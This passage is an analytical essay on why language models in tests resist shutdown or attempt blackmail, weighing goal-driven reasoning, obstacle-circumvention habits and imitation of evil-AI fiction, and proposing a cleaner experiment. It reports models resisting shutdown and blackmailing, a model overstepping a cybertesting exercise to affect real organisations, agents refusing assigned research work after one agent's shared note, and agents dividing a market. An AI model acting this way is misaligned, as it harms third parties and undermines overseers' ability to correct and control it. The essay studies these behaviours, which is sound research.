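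A model may also have a general habit of getting round obstacles and treat shutdown as one of them. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned model so far, but sometimes took concerning actions to get past whatever was blocking a task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a serious case in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Its assignment was to find the data, so this looks more like excessive persistence than self-defence.

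Palisade's researchers suggested that reinforcement learning could create such a habit because it mostly rewards correct final answers, so a model may learn to ignore instructions that get in the way. The OLMo-3 results don't fit this explanation neatly, since the same kind of training eventually lowered the rate of self-protective answers. But a habit learned from working with tools might not show up in a written benchmark.

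### Evil robots in the training data

Anthropic now has a different explanation for the blackmail. It believes the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*. Language models first learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing, including science fiction, so a model given a scenario with an affair and a shutdown at five o'clock may continue the story the way such stories usually go.

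In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that Claude 4 fell back on what it had learned from this writing because its safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations and included hardly any examples of an AI working independently with tools. In a related test, the model behaved considerably worse when they changed the AI's name so that it was no longer playing Claude. They then trained a model on stories about admirable AI systems and on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. This training cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories didn't mention blackmail.

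This is good evidence that stories affect how a model behaves, but it doesn't prove that stories about evil robots caused the blackmail. A treatment can work without reversing the original cause, as aspirin does for a headache. A stronger test would remove such stories from the training text and retrain the same model from scratch. Chin also reports that Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its written reasoning treated the situation as real, which is the opposite of what one might expect from a model knowingly acting out a story. But a model can follow a familiar plot without recognising it as fiction, and it may also behave better when it suspects a test.

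If the story explanation is right, the writings on instrumental convergence may have helped produce the behaviour they predicted. Many texts online describe Omohundro's chess robot and Russell's coffee robot. A model could have learned from them that AIs resist being switched off, and could imitate this without reasoning that it must stay on to achieve its goal.

Attempts to fix the problem are also relevant to Hendrycks's argument. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on thousands of scenarios resembling the tests, keeping only examples in which it behaved well. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the model also explained its refusals in these examples, the rate fell to 3 per cent. Training on conversations in which the model advised people about their own ethical dilemmas worked just as well, with about a twenty-eighth as much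 text.

So developers can select against self-preservation. But although Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on scenarios like those in the test, it misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Developers who select only for good results on a known test may get a system that merely appears safe, as Hendrycks warned. Anthropic says its checks can't yet rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

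### Sixteen models, or two?

Chin argues that the behaviour can't be a quirk of one company's training, because Anthropic found blackmail or something similar in models from every developer it tested. Chin adds that Anthropic, Palisade and Apollo reached similar results independently. But developers train their models on much the same internet text with similar methods, and Hendrycks expects them to copy whatever works for their competitors. Although the tests were independent, the models may behave alike because they were all trained on the same stories about evil robots.

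By a standard statistical formula, the average of *n* results that have a correlation of ρ with one another contains as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent results. With 16 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is 16/8.5, or about 1.9 independent results, and even a thousand models would be equivalent to slightly less than two. The true correlation might be higher or lower, but adding more models of the same kind would not help much.

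Agents can also come to behave alike while they are working. The Chinese report on Anthropic's risk assessment describes several agents that were looking for training data that would cause bad behaviour and that human reviewers would probably miss. One agent wrote in their shared notepad that it was uncomfortable with helping to avoid safety monitoring, and the others then refused to continue as well. Three days into the task, a supervisor noticed how slowly the work was going. The other agents had read the moral conclusion in the first agent's note, though someone who saw only the refusals might have thought that each agent had reached it separately.

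*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes a related process in markets. Language-model agents that behave well on their own can end up dividing a market between them, although nobody has told them to and each is pursuing its own goal. Incentives make their behaviour similar as each adapts to the others, so the result doesn't show what agents would do if they had never met.

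The models also differ a great deal, which their shared origins can't explain. In Palisade's test, Grok 4 resisted shutdown, while Claude mostly complied. In the starvation test, GPT-4o attacked, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared. These models were trained on many of the same books and websites, so the differences probably come largely from each company's later training. Similar systems can therefore behave differently in the same situation, which is also a problem for the idea that all intelligent species end up behaving alike.

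### What a cleaner test would need

To test for convergence, researchers would need agents that have never read anything by humans. They could train simple agents from scratch in simulated worlds, using different learning methods and giving each agent a different goal. They would have to train the agents separately so that none could copy another. If the agents still learned to protect themselves, human stories could not be the reason.

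The goals should include some that don't require survival. Otherwise an agent that has worked out that survival is useful would behave just like one that values it for its own sake. Researchers could also vary what the agent loses by stopping, and compare shutdown with an ordinary obstacle such as a locked file:

| What drives the agent | Shutdown would ruin the task | Another agent would finish the task | A locked file blocks the task |
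|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from its goal | Resists | Accepts shutdown | Tries to get past it |
| Valuing its own survival | Resists | Resists | Has no special reason to act |
| A habit of getting round obstacles | Resists | Resists | Tries to get past it |

Most of the experiments resemble the first column, where all three agents do the same thing. The DeepMind researchers came close to the second column when they told models that a more capable system would replace them. But their instructions were also clearer this time, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of having a replacement.

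The agents would also need clear instructions and a harmless way to reach their goal, so that getting round a shutdown would be a choice rather than their only option. The researchers would need about 200 runs in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a 10 per cent rate of resistance from a 20 per cent rate. The study by Lynch and colleagues had 20 runs per model, and the starvation test probably had six.

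Agents trained in this way would be far simpler than language models and might never learn to foresee a shutdown. People would also still design their worlds, and if every world rewarded gathering resources early, the agents might all learn to do so for that reason alone. The worlds would therefore have to vary as much as the goals.
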